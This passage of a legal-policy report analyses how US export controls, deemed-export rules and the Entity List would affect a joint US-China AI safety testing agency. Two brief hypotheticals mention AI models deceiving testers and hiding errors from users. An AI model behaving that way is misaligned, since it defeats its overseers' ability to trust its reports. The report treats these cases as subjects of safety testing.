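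But this reply justifies controlling particular answers more easily than controlling a whole model. Most of what Fable 5 wrote for its customers was not controlled technology under any reading of the rules. As the Harvard Law Review essay objects, BIS also does not ordinarily treat the possibility of someone obtaining technology as a release of it. The regulations and BIS's past practice favour the order's critics, although no court has ruled on the point.

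If the government's broader position is right, it also affects people who use a model indirectly through other software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warns that companies might have to control any internal tool or AI agent that passes requests to a restricted model. A foreign employee could receive a deemed export by using such a tool, perhaps without knowing which model the tool used. A joint agency would have the same problem with an automated testing system. If a Chinese specialist wrote the questions and the system sent them to the model, the laboratory might need a licence even though the specialist never logged in.

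BIS could have used its November 2026 rule to settle whether a remote user receives an export, but it did not. The rule removes 4E091 and restricts remote use of computing power. Morrison Foerster explains that it restricts remote use by requiring a licence to export chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them in certain ways. Because the licence covers the export of the chips, BIS did not have to decide whether the remote user also receives an export.

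### The bill in Congress and the customer's lawsuit

A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It would amend the 2018 Act so that BIS could regulate remote access to items as well as their export, reexport and transfer, and could issue licences and impose penalties accordingly. The bill was still pending in late June.

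Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act have said that BIS lacks the power to require a licence for remote access. *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, 2026) quotes Lawler, the sponsor, as saying that existing controls on physical exports "do not apply to remote access of items". FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, wrote on 25 June that BIS had no authority to require a licence when foreigners train AI models remotely on American chips. The Anthropic order, issued almost two weeks earlier, was based on the assumption that BIS could require a licence for remote use of a model.

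Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS needs new authority before it can control remote access. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because only the House has passed the bill, its backers talk mainly about rented chips, and legislators sometimes write a power into law to settle whether an agency already has it. If the bill became law, the joint agency could no longer assume that no export occurs when a tester in Vienna queries a model in Oregon.

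The courts might have answered the question sooner. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and said it had a contractual right to use the model.

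Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. The government can argue that the case is now moot because there is no order left to suspend. Legion can answer that Commerce could still issue another. Until a court decides, a laboratory that receives such a letter will probably comply at once and say publicly that it disagrees, as Anthropic did.

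### Foreign government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had helped probe Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. The order came too late to affect that work, but from 12 June it covered AISI and every other foreign government body, and the second letter exempted only American organisations. If Commerce's view of remote access was correct, AISI would have needed a licence to use either model until 30 June.

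Anthropic's statements don't show whether AISI had to stop any tests that were running on 12 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government restricted access for foreign safety institutes, among others. It also reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later because of the order. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September.

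Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had received it, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist, in line with the Trump administration. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more capacity overall than its American counterpart.

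There is not enough evidence to attribute Anthropic's decision to the June order. Anthropic has not explained it, and OpenAI gave AISI its GPT-6 Astra model to test before releasing it the same month. But a foreign tester evidently needs the laboratory's cooperation as well as legal permission, and the government can influence a laboratory without using the law. Chatham House reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

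### Joint tests that a letter could stop

Suppose a mixed team from the joint agency is three weeks into a six-week test of how well an unreleased model can attack computer networks. On a Friday evening, the laboratory receives a letter with the same terms as the one Anthropic received. The agency and its Chinese specialists are foreign persons, so the laboratory has to cut off their access that night or risk penalties. Commerce doesn't have to publish a rule, invite comments or warn the agency. Since the letter goes to the laboratory, the agency might not learn of it until its team loses access to the model.

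The team's American members are not foreign persons, but they might lose access too because they would be using the model on behalf of a foreign organisation. The laboratory could also shut everyone out as a precaution, as Anthropic did.

The agency could reduce that last risk by giving the laboratory a verified list of testers and their nationalities, with a separate account for each tester. The laboratory could then cut off some testers and keep others, which Anthropic could not do with its customers at short notice. The list would not help the Chinese testers, who would still need a licence.

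A better remedy might be for Commerce to exempt the joint agency and its foreign employees, as the letter of 26 June did for certain named organisations. But the June order rested on the risk that Chinese military intelligence would obtain the models, and officials who believed in that risk would be reluctant to exempt a team that included specialists sent by the Chinese government. They would be most reluctant when the models had dangerous hacking abilities, and those are among the models the agency would most need to test.

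A contract with the laboratory would offer little protection. Legion said it had a contractual right to Fable 5 and lost access anyway. Researchers at the University of Surrey who studied the episode advise mid-sized countries to negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. The joint agency could seek a similar guarantee from the United States in its founding agreement, such as notice before Commerce interrupts a test already under way. Commerce would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and it regarded June 2026 as one.

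The agency can also limit its losses by having teams record their scores and send them to the secretariat each week. The June order restricted the models, not what people had already learned from them, and benchmark scores are not "technology" under the export rules. A team that reported weekly would still have three weeks of results when the letter came.

No second order restricting an AI model had become public by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that BIS has stopped issuing them, because it can send a letter to a company without publishing it. The June order became known only because Anthropic announced it and officials talked to reporters. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead use the temporary 0Y521 series to publish a control for models above some technical threshold. Such a control might be stricter than the present rules, but the international agency would know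 which models needed a licence before it planned a test.

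## Sharing with foreign nationals: the deemed-export rule

Under the "deemed export" rule, an American engineer who explains unpublished source code to a Chinese colleague in the same office counts as exporting it to China. The rule would apply almost daily in joint testing, because American and Chinese specialists would work side by side. However, it requires no licence for most safety work.

### Nationality and release

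Section 734.13 of the EAR applies to releases of technology and source code, but not object code, to foreign persons in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats such a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, regardless of birthplace. A release to a researcher who was born in Shanghai and later became a Canadian citizen is therefore an export to Canada, while a release to a Canadian who later gained permanent residence in China is an export to China.

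The rule applies only to foreign persons, and BIS's *Deemed exports* confirms that naturalised citizens and green-card holders are exempt. An employer may be unsure of someone's status, for example because of information connecting the person with missile or nuclear work. The employer can then ask BIS, which will look at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

A release requires the foreign person to learn something, so walking past a locked server isn't enough. A person can also cause a release to themselves. A foreign employee who opens controlled files with a borrowed password needs the same authorisation a colleague would need to hand them over.

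BIS doesn't count access to an encrypted file as a release if the file is unclassified, has end-to-end encryption that meets a federal standard or is equally effective, and isn't deliberately stored in China or another Country Group D:5 country. A laboratory could therefore keep a backup on the secretariat's server in Vienna, even if a Chinese administrator ran the server, as long as nobody there had the key.

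Section 734.17 defines exports of encryption software separately. Inside the United States, the definition covers a transfer to "an embassy or affiliate of a foreign country" but does not mention individual foreign employees. A Chinese programmer at an American company could therefore probably work on such code without causing an export. Giving the same code to a visiting Chinese government delegation would be riskier, because the delegation might count as an affiliate.

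### When a release needs a licence

A deemed export to a foreign national needs a licence only if sending the same information to that person's country would need one. Most unpublished safety code, training details and model weights are EAR99, so a laboratory can show them to a Chinese employee in San Francisco without applying to BIS for a licence, unless a restricted party or use is involved or BIS has issued a special order. BIS issued such an order to Anthropic in June 2026, and it covered the company's own foreign staff.

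The rule matters more for information with a control number. A laboratory will probably need a licence to show a Chinese evaluator a test transcript that contains controlled pathogen technology, wherever the evaluator is. It will probably also need one to share technology for developing intrusion software, unless an exception for defensive work applies.

The rule affects how a mixed team should divide its work. In most cases, Chinese members could write test questions and see the scores without a licence. If an answer might contain controlled technology, an American colleague could read it first and remove the sensitive passages. The team would lose some of the benefit of joint testing, because its Chinese members would have to trust the American's account of what the model wrote.

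### The exclusion for AI chip technology

BIS controls the technology behind advanced AI chips tightly when it leaves the country, but much less tightly when a Chinese engineer sees it in the United States. As of 8 June 2026, section 742.6(a)(6) in eCFR's *Regional stability* requires licences for chips under 3A090, computers under 4A090 and their associated software and technology, as well as for certain chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory. Paragraph (iv) exempts deemed exports and deemed re-exports from all these requirements.

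Under that text, an American chip designer needs a licence to email the unpublished layout of a leading AI chip to Beijing, but not to explain it to a Chinese colleague in California. The exclusion isn't limited to employees, so it could also cover a visiting specialist. But the visitor would need a licence to carry the layout home, because that would be an actual export. BIS might also argue that someone visiting on behalf of a Chinese organisation is receiving the information for that organisation.

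The exclusion probably still applies after the November 2026 rule on advanced computing. Neither the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes mentions the exclusion's removal. But the rule did amend the neighbouring paragraph on AI chips, so a laboratory should check the current wording of section 742.6 before relying on the exclusion.

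The exclusion has been controversial inside the government. It took effect on 7 October 2022, and a year later BIS invited comments on how its chip controls should apply to deemed exports, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) has warned that excluding deemed exports could pose a significant risk of unauthorised technology releases. It also describes how China acquires foreign technology for military use through imports, investments, joint ventures and espionage.

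The same auditors reviewed 76 of the 17,801 applications for exports to China that BIS had approved in the five years to September 2022 and found that none broke the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. That period ended a week before the exclusion began, so the result is no evidence that releases under the exclusion have been safe. Such releases also produce no licence applications to audit.

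The exclusion also leaves other controls in place. Control number 3E001 covers technology for many kinds of electronics, and some of that technology needs a licence for reasons unrelated to section 742.6(a)(6). A document on an AI chip could contain both technology controlled under that section and technology controlled for other reasons.

Stricter rules apply to some newer chip technology, including technology for developing or producing chips with "gate-all-around" transistors, in which the part that controls the current surrounds the channel it flows through. Under section 742.6(a)(10), this technology has the control number 3E905, and the usual exclusions for deemed exports don't cover its release to Chinese nationals. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* explains that BIS added these controls in September 2024, together with exclusions meant to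 avoid disrupting research and a general licence that requires annual reports. The general licence covers some releases of gate-all-around technology, so companies don't have to apply separately for each employee.

A company can continue to share several other technologies in the same paragraph, including some used in quantum computing, with Chinese nationals who already worked for it on 6 September 2024, if they are not on a restricted list. It generally needs a licence to share them with those hired later. A joint agency would rarely want any of this information, because an inspector can check how a data centre uses its chips without knowing how a factory makes the transistors.

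The abandoned control on model weights also excluded deemed exports to permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in certain favoured countries. BIS would therefore have let Chinese employees of those companies work with weights that it meant to keep out of China.

### When a Chinese colleague opens the file in Vienna

A similar rule applies abroad. Under section 734.14, releasing technology or source code to someone in Austria who is not Austrian is a "deemed re-export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the secretariat lawfully received an American file and a Chinese staff member opened it in the Vienna office, this could count as a re-export to China.

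The deemed-export rule is simple to apply to most safety material. Under section 734.20, no deemed re-export takes place if the agency may lawfully hold the information and knows that the staff member's country could receive it without a licence or under a licence exception. An EAR99 report on why a safeguard failed meets this test for China, provided no restricted party or use is involved. Because the provision depends on what the agency knows, the agency would need a reliable record of each employee's citizenship and residency.

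The exclusion for AI chip technology also covers deemed re-exports. If the exclusion still stands and the secretariat has lawfully received the design of a chip's location-reporting feature, the secretariat's Chinese engineers could read the design in Vienna without a separate licence under that paragraph. Sending it to colleagues in Beijing would be an ordinary re-export, which the exclusion does not cover.

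Suppose instead that the secretariat has a licence to receive technology for developing intrusion software, and that the licence doesn't cover Chinese staff. Section 734.20 has an easy route for permanent and regular employees who are nationals only of countries in Group A:5, a list of close US partners that excludes China. Employees of other nationalities can still qualify without a licence, but the agency has to meet several conditions:

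- The employee has worked, or will work, for the agency for at least a year, or is a full-time contractor under its direction, and is not barred from receiving US exports.
- The release takes place in the United States or in a country where the agency is located, operates or conducts official business.
- The agency has effective procedures to stop the information reaching prohibited users or destinations.
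- The employee has a security clearance from the host government, or the agency runs a screening programme that meets BIS's requirements. Some British, Canadian, Australian and Dutch organisations can use separate arrangements instead.

The screening programme would be the main difficulty. The agency would have to get a non-disclosure agreement from each employee and check for "substantive contacts" with Country Group D:5, which includes China. Such contacts include regular travel to China, continuing contact with Chinese nationals, and a home in China or a salary from there. Under the regulation, nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access", but an employee with substantive contacts is presumed to raise a risk of diversion unless BIS decides otherwise.

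A Chinese computer scientist who had lived in Vienna for twenty years might pass, but an official on loan from a ministry in Beijing almost certainly would not, because the ministry would probably still be paying their salary and expecting them back. The joint agency would need such officials, because China would be unlikely to rely on a secretariat if none of its own officials could read the most sensitive files.

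BIS also requires the organisation to keep its screening records for at least five years and to show them to US investigators on request. A private company in Austria might accept this, but international organisations usually insist that no member state can demand their files. China would have particular reason to object, because the records would cover its nationals' travel and contacts. The agency would probably do better to negotiate a licence that named the staff or the posts it covered.

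### Three employees

A Chinese engineer on a work visa joins a laboratory in California. She can read the source code of its safeguards and work on its unpublished weights without a licence, since both are normally EAR99. If the exclusion in section 742.6(a)(6) still applies, she can also discuss the design of the AI chips the laboratory uses. She probably needs a licence to see the controlled pathogen transcript. If she downloads files to her laptop while in Shanghai, that is an actual export to China. She would still not need a licence for the EAR99 code, but she would need one for the chip design.

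Her colleague is also a Chinese citizen but has a US green card. He is not a foreign person, so the laboratory can show him all these materials, including the pathogen transcript, without making a deemed export. If he explains the transcript to the engineer on the work visa, he is responsible for that release. If he leaves for a job at the secretariat, a file sent to him there for the agency's use is an export to a foreign organisation, despite his green card.

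A tester at the Vienna secretariat is a Chinese citizen by birth who later also became a Canadian citizen. China doesn't recognise dual nationality, but BIS applies its own test and normally treats her as Canadian because that is her most recent citizenship. She can read technology that the agency lawfully holds if it could go to Canada without a licence, even when a colleague with only Chinese citizenship can't. She can't use the easier route for nationals of Group A:5 countries, which is open only to people with no other nationality. If she had been born Canadian and later obtained permanent residence in China, BIS would treat a release to her as a re-export to China.

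### Getting a licence

The American employer applies to BIS for a deemed-export licence. It must identify the employee and the technology, describe the work, and explain how it will prevent access to anything the licence doesn't cover. BIS then has nine days for an initial review, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. If it refers the application to other agencies, they have 30 days to make a recommendation, and disagreements go to an interagency committee and sometimes to a more senior one. BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but some periods don't count toward that limit, such as time spent waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

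BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications of all kinds in 2025, in an average of 62 days. BIS said this was well within the 90-day benchmark and close to the 2024 average of 60 days, despite a 43-day government shutdown. But the US-China Business Council (2026) points out that the average was only 38 days in 2023, and BIS processed nearly 20% fewer applications in 2025 than it did that year.

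These averages cover shipments of goods as well as deemed exports, and leave out applications that BIS hasn't finished processing. In the US-China Business Council's survey, some companies had applications pending for one to two years, while 56% said comparable licences had taken one to three months before the present administration. The council represents American companies that do business with China and want faster decisions, so its members may be unusually exposed to delays. But a July letter from critics in Congress, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), also cites reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely, and says the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff.

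Even the average wait would be too long for many joint tests. If a laboratory gave the agency four weeks to test a model before its release, a Chinese specialist who applied on the first day would probably still be waiting when the model came out. The agency would have to obtain licences for its regular testers in advance, worded broadly enough to cover models that didn't yet exist.

### Penalties and hiring law

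The government has punished unlicensed deemed exports, although the civil cases have often ended in modest settlements. In 2014 Intevac, a California technology company, paid $115,000 to settle charges that included releasing controlled technology to a Russian engineer at its headquarters. BIS alleged that the engineer's access continued after the company realised it needed a licence. A laboratory that discovers it has shared technology without a required licence should therefore cut off access at once, even if it expects BIS to approve its application.

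Individuals can go to prison for sharing restricted research, even on an American campus. In 2009 a federal judge sentenced J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, to four years in prison after a jury convicted him of offences connected with a US Air Force drone project. Roth had given two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to restricted technical data. The prosecution relied on the State Department's arms rules, not the EAR.

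An employer that hires only US citizens to avoid deemed exports can violate the Immigration and Nationality Act, which generally forbids discrimination by citizenship status against US citizens, refugees, asylees and many permanent residents. These people are not foreign persons under the EAR, so the export rules are no reason to reject them. A Chinese engineer on a work visa has less protection against discrimination by citizenship status, but federal law also restricts discrimination by national origin.

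In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claims that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens. Among other things, the company had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport. A laboratory choosing staff for a mixed team should keep its export checks separate from its hiring checks. It can ask everyone who will handle controlled technology the same questions about their status, and restrict access only where the EAR require a licence. Excluding everyone with a Chinese surname or birthplace would be legally risky and would shut out many people whom the export rules treat the same as other Americans.

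## The Entity List: how it works and what it stops

Most ordinary safety code can go to China without a licence, so a laboratory can rarely be stopped from sharing it with a researcher just because the researcher is Chinese. The researcher's employer may be a bigger obstacle, because if it is on the Entity List, the laboratory will usually need a licence to share any unpublished material that the EAR cover, however harmless.

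### Getting onto the list and off it

BIS first published the list in February 1997 to identify organisations that might divert exports to weapons of mass destruction programmes. The grounds for listing are now much broader. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* requires the US government to have reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that a foreign organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The organisation need not have broken the export rules or handled an American product. It can be listed for something outside its control, such as its home government's sustained failure to cooperate with American checks on how exports are used.

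The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the other members are the State, Defense and Energy Departments and, when appropriate, the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee can add an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry. If Commerce, State and Energy want to remove a Chinese institute so that it can work with the joint agency, but Defense objects, the institute stays on the list.

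The August 2026 text in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* lets a dissatisfied department appeal to two higher committees in turn and then to the President. The institute can also ask to be removed from the list, but the restrictions still apply while the committee considers the request, and the institute can't use BIS's ordinary appeals process if the committee refuses.

Diplomacy can affect these decisions. In January 2025 the committee removed three Indian nuclear organisations from the list, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Center. The rule in the Federal Register (2025) says removing them would reduce barriers to energy cooperation, including joint research. This is an encouraging precedent for a joint agency, although the rule also relies on a US–India partnership, and the US has no real equivalent with China.

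Diplomacy can also delay a listing. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that an interagency panel approved adding the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The joint agency would therefore have to keep checking the list, because one of its Chinese partners could already be approved for listing and be added as soon as a rule is published.

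### What a listing does to ordinary safety information

Each entry lists which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications. Some entries cover only certain items, but many cover everything subject to the EAR. According to BIS's *Entity List* page, these broader entries apply even to EAR99 items that could otherwise go to the same country without a licence.

For most safety work, this makes the list much stricter than the technology controls. If a Chinese university's entry covers all items, an American laboratory needs a licence to send it the source code of an ordinary safeguard, unpublished training details, model weights or an engineering explanation of why a safeguard failed. The technology controls depend largely on how sensitive the information is, but a typical Entity List entry depends only on who is involved in the transaction.

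The laboratory would probably not get the licence. The most common review policy is a "presumption of denial", which means BIS expects to refuse unless the applicant gives it a good reason not to. The entry for Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that the committee listed in January 2025, applies this policy and requires a licence for all items. If an application comes under more than one policy, for example because the information has its own control number, BIS will refuse it if any of those policies requires refusal.

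Licence exceptions are normally unavailable too, unless the organisation's entry allows them. The government occasionally permits them for an international project. BIS gives the example of JSC Integral, a listed company involved with the International Space Station, which can receive some exports under an exception for government work.

Some rules that loosen controls on particular kinds of technology do not remove the Entity List's licence requirement. The exclusion that lets Chinese engineers in California discuss AI chip design removes only the licence requirements in one section of the EAR. The Entity List requirement is separate, so it would still apply to an engineer who worked for a listed institute. Similarly, the exception for vulnerability disclosure takes some information out of control number 4E001, but not out of the EAR. A laboratory that found a flaw in a listed company's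 software might therefore need a licence to give that company unpublished technical details for repairing it. An exemption for work on technical standards could help in some cases.

### What a laboratory can still do with a listed organisation

BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, confirms that US companies can deal with organisations on the Entity List. BIS treats any such dealing as a "red flag", a warning sign that calls for extra checks, but the licence requirement applies only to items subject to the EAR.

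The EAR don't cover published safety reports, freely downloadable model weights or benchmark scores, so a laboratory can give these to a listed institute. The two can also do fundamental research together, although the laboratory might need a licence to share its confidential training data.

Attending a meeting with someone from a listed organisation is not an export. An American engineer could discuss which dangerous abilities the agency should test for first, or how often a model tried to deceive its testers, but would need to stop before explaining the unpublished change in training that reduced the deception. Before a meeting with listed participants, the engineer's laboratory would be wise to clear its slides and agree on which technical questions its staff will decline to answer.

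The rules are looser for information coming into the United States. BIS has no jurisdiction over imports, so an American laboratory can generally receive a listed organisation's test results or incident reports without a BIS licence. If the organisation sends back American software or technology, the laboratory should check that the original export was lawful.

Replying to a listed laboratory is harder than receiving its reports. Suppose that a listed Chinese laboratory reports that its model has begun to hide errors from its users, and an American engineer recognises the problem from unpublished work at her company. She can read the report, ask questions and recommend published papers, but she would probably need a licence to explain her company's solution. A channel for exchanging warnings could therefore let both sides describe problems, while engineering advice went mostly from the listed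 laboratory to the Americans.

Institutions may be more cautious than the law requires. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List* describes a general practice of declining activities with listed organisations, including visits and guest lectures. The lab's leaders can make exceptions after an export review, and the document suggests they consider the risk of not engaging, among other things. An AI company with a similar policy might refuse to send anyone to a lawful meeting.

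### When a listed organisation's employee represents China

China might well want to send specialists from listed institutes to the joint agency as government delegates, or lend them to the secretariat for a few years. BIS's guidance suggests that the restrictions on their employers would still apply to them in those roles.

The closest example is in BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013. An Indian citizen on sabbatical from a listed Indian organisation wants to join an American company's training programme, where he would learn about proprietary technology that doesn't need a licence for India. BIS says the company needs a licence anyway, because he still works for the listed organisation and BIS treats a transfer of technology to him as a transfer to his employer. The answer applies to any technology subject to the EAR.

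A Chinese specialist on loan to the secretariat from a listed institute is in much the same position if the institute still employs her. BIS does not specifically discuss government delegates in either set of answers, but in the newer set it says without qualification that a listed organisation's employees are subject to the same licensing requirements as their employer, so being a delegate would be a weak argument against those requirements.

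The result depends heavily on the person's exact relationship with the organisation:

| Person | How BIS treats a release of covered technology to them |
|---|---|
| Current employee, officer or trustee of a listed organisation | Like a release to the organisation |
| Employee on sabbatical | Like a release to the organisation |
| Someone else representing a listed organisation | May need a licence |
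| Student at a listed university | Not like a release to the university, but a red flag |
| Former employee | Not like a release to the former employer, but a red flag |

A specialist who resigned from a listed institute to join a government ministry would therefore be easier to work with than one on leave from the institute. The agency should ask who employs and pays each seconded official, and whether the official has a post to return to. An official who had formally resigned but still worked for the institute might count as its representative.

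The Entity List applies when a listed organisation is a party to the transaction. BIS defines the relevant parties as the purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee and end-user. If a laboratory sends a report to the secretariat in Vienna for the secretariat's own use, the secretariat is the ultimate consignee and probably the end-user. A listed institute in Beijing does not become either one just because one of its employees works at the secretariat.

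However, BIS says that releasing technology or source code abroad to an employee of a listed organisation may need a licence, so the secretariat may need one before letting that employee open the file. The secretariat could argue that section 734.20 permits the release, because that section treats staff according to their nationality and EAR99 information can normally go to China. But BIS's sabbatical example treats the employer as the recipient, so a rule based on the employee's nationality wouldn't clearly permit the release. Until BIS says otherwise, the secretariat would be safer keeping such files from these employees.

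The laboratory can't leave all of this to the secretariat. If it briefs a mixed team by video, knowing that a listed institute's employee is watching, it makes the release itself. It could also break the rules by sending the secretariat a file that it knows someone there will share unlawfully.

Chinese ministries raise a similar problem, because a ministry that is not on the list might pass the agency's reports to listed institutes for technical advice. If the laboratory knows that a listed institute will receive and use its report, the institute is an end-user and the laboratory needs a licence, even if it emailed the report to the ministry. The agency could label reports that members must not pass to listed organisations, but the laboratory would still have to judge whether the ministry would comply.

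### Companies that listed organisations own

A listing currently covers an organisation's branches and operating divisions but not a subsidiary that is a separate legal entity. A listed Chinese AI company could therefore own a safety testing firm that doesn't need a licence to receive EAR99 code. The laboratory would have to make sure the firm was not acting as a front for its owner.

BIS briefly closed this gap with *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. The rule automatically applied Entity List restrictions to any foreign company that was at least 50% owned by one or more listed organisations. Their stakes were added together, so a company was covered if one listed organisation owned 30% and another 20%. The Wire China reported that the rule extended the list to more than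 20,000 additional companies.

BIS adopted the rule because listed organisations could set up new companies faster than the committee could list them. It borrowed the 50% test from the Treasury's sanctions programme. The rule makes exporters responsible for finding out who owns the companies they deal with, and they can be liable even if they didn't know about the ownership. A significant minority stake held by a listed organisation is a red flag. If an exporter knows that listed organisations own part of a company but doesn't know how much, it has to find out, apply for a licence or find an exception before going ahead.

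The rule was in force for only about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the US and China. China also extended its suspension of measures against certain American organisations by two months, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) attributes to the latest round of trade talks.

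Unless BIS acts again, the Affiliates Rule will return in January. A Chinese testing firm that could lawfully receive a safeguard's source code in December might then need a licence for the next version, even if nothing at the firm had changed. The joint agency should ask its Chinese partners for their ownership records now, including shares held by companies further up the ownership chain. The committee can exempt an affiliate that poses no significant risk of diversion, but this requires a unanimous vote because it changes an entry on the list.

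### Advice to military intelligence

Other restrictions apply to what US persons do, and can prohibit advice even if nobody exports an item. Under the eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, a US person needs a licence to support Chinese military intelligence. "Support" includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist or benefit a military-intelligence organisation. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial.

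BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* defines military-intelligence organisations as the intelligence or reconnaissance bodies of a country's armed services or national guard. For China it names the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department as an example, but other Chinese military-intelligence bodies count too. The definition doesn't include civilian ministries or ordinary universities.

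Suppose an American employee of the secretariat teaches a private course on finding hidden abilities in AI models, and knows that one of the students works for the Intelligence Bureau. The teacher could break the rule even if every slide came from a published paper. Section 744.6 expressly exempts published information from its restrictions on support for chipmaking, but has no similar exemption for support to military intelligence. Posting the same slides on a public website would be much safer, because the teacher would not be performing a service for the bureau.

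The rule also affects help with training AI models. In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) warned that a US person may need a licence to support the training of a model for a company headquartered in China, if the person knows that the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Helping a Chinese developer train its model to refuse dangerous requests would count as supporting its training, even though the purpose is safety. This restriction would not apply if the US person did not know of a prohibited use.

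US government employees are exempt from the military-intelligence restriction when they perform official duties for a programme authorised by law. The exemption also covers some contractors. An American official could therefore attend a joint exercise that included Chinese military-intelligence staff, if the exercise was part of such a programme. Encouragement from the US government would not be enough to exempt a laboratory's engineer, and an American on the secretariat's payroll would not be exempt either. The exemption is also unavailable when a US agency acts as an agent for someone outside the US government, so American officials should attend for the United States rather than for the joint agency.

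These restrictions could widen. Congress authorized BIS in December 2022 to control Americans' activities relating to specific foreign military, security or intelligence services. BIS proposed using this authority in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). As of August 2026, section 744.6 still covered only activities related to weapons, chipmaking and military intelligence.

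### The Pentagon's list

The Pentagon has its own list of Chinese military companies, and added Alibaba and Baidu to it in June 2026. This list doesn't itself restrict exports, though it is easy to confuse with the Entity List. Its legal effect is mainly to limit what the Defense Department can buy and from whom. BIS describes four main lists of its own: the Entity List, the Denied Persons List, the Military End-User List and the Unverified List. A laboratory has to check all four, as well as the Treasury and State Department lists.

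If a Chinese company is on the Pentagon's list but none of the others, an American laboratory can generally send it EAR99 safety code without a licence. The laboratory should still find out why the Pentagon listed the company. If the reasons included work for Chinese military intelligence, the laboratory might know enough about the code's likely use to need a licence.

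## Chinese AI safety partners on the list: Zhipu and the Beijing Academy

Two Chinese organisations that joined international AI safety work early are now on the Entity List. Zhipu AI was the first Chinese company to sign the safety commitments that leading AI developers made in Seoul in 2024. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, has brought Chinese and Western experts together to discuss AI risks. Both entries cover everything subject to the EAR, so an American laboratory needs a licence to send either organisation even the source code of an ordinary safeguard. BIS reviews applications for these licences with a presumption of denial.

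### Zhipu

Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing and develops the GLM family of language models. On 21 May 2024, Zhipu and 15 other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that the companies pledged to write safety frameworks with concrete risk thresholds that would trigger protective action.

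Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign in Seoul, so it was an obvious partner for American companies that wanted to compare their safety frameworks with a Chinese company's. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, called the absence of Chinese firms a substantial limitation. Two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed in Paris the following February.

By then Zhipu was on the Entity List. BIS had added it and nine related companies on 16 January 2025. BIS said in the Federal Register that the companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It did not name a military project, a customer or a model.

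In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, Zhipu strongly opposed the decision and said it had no factual basis. It did not discuss the military allegation in detail and wrote mostly about its business. It said the listing would not materially affect that business because it had developed its own core technology. It also promised to keep taking part in global AI while following "the highest safety standards".

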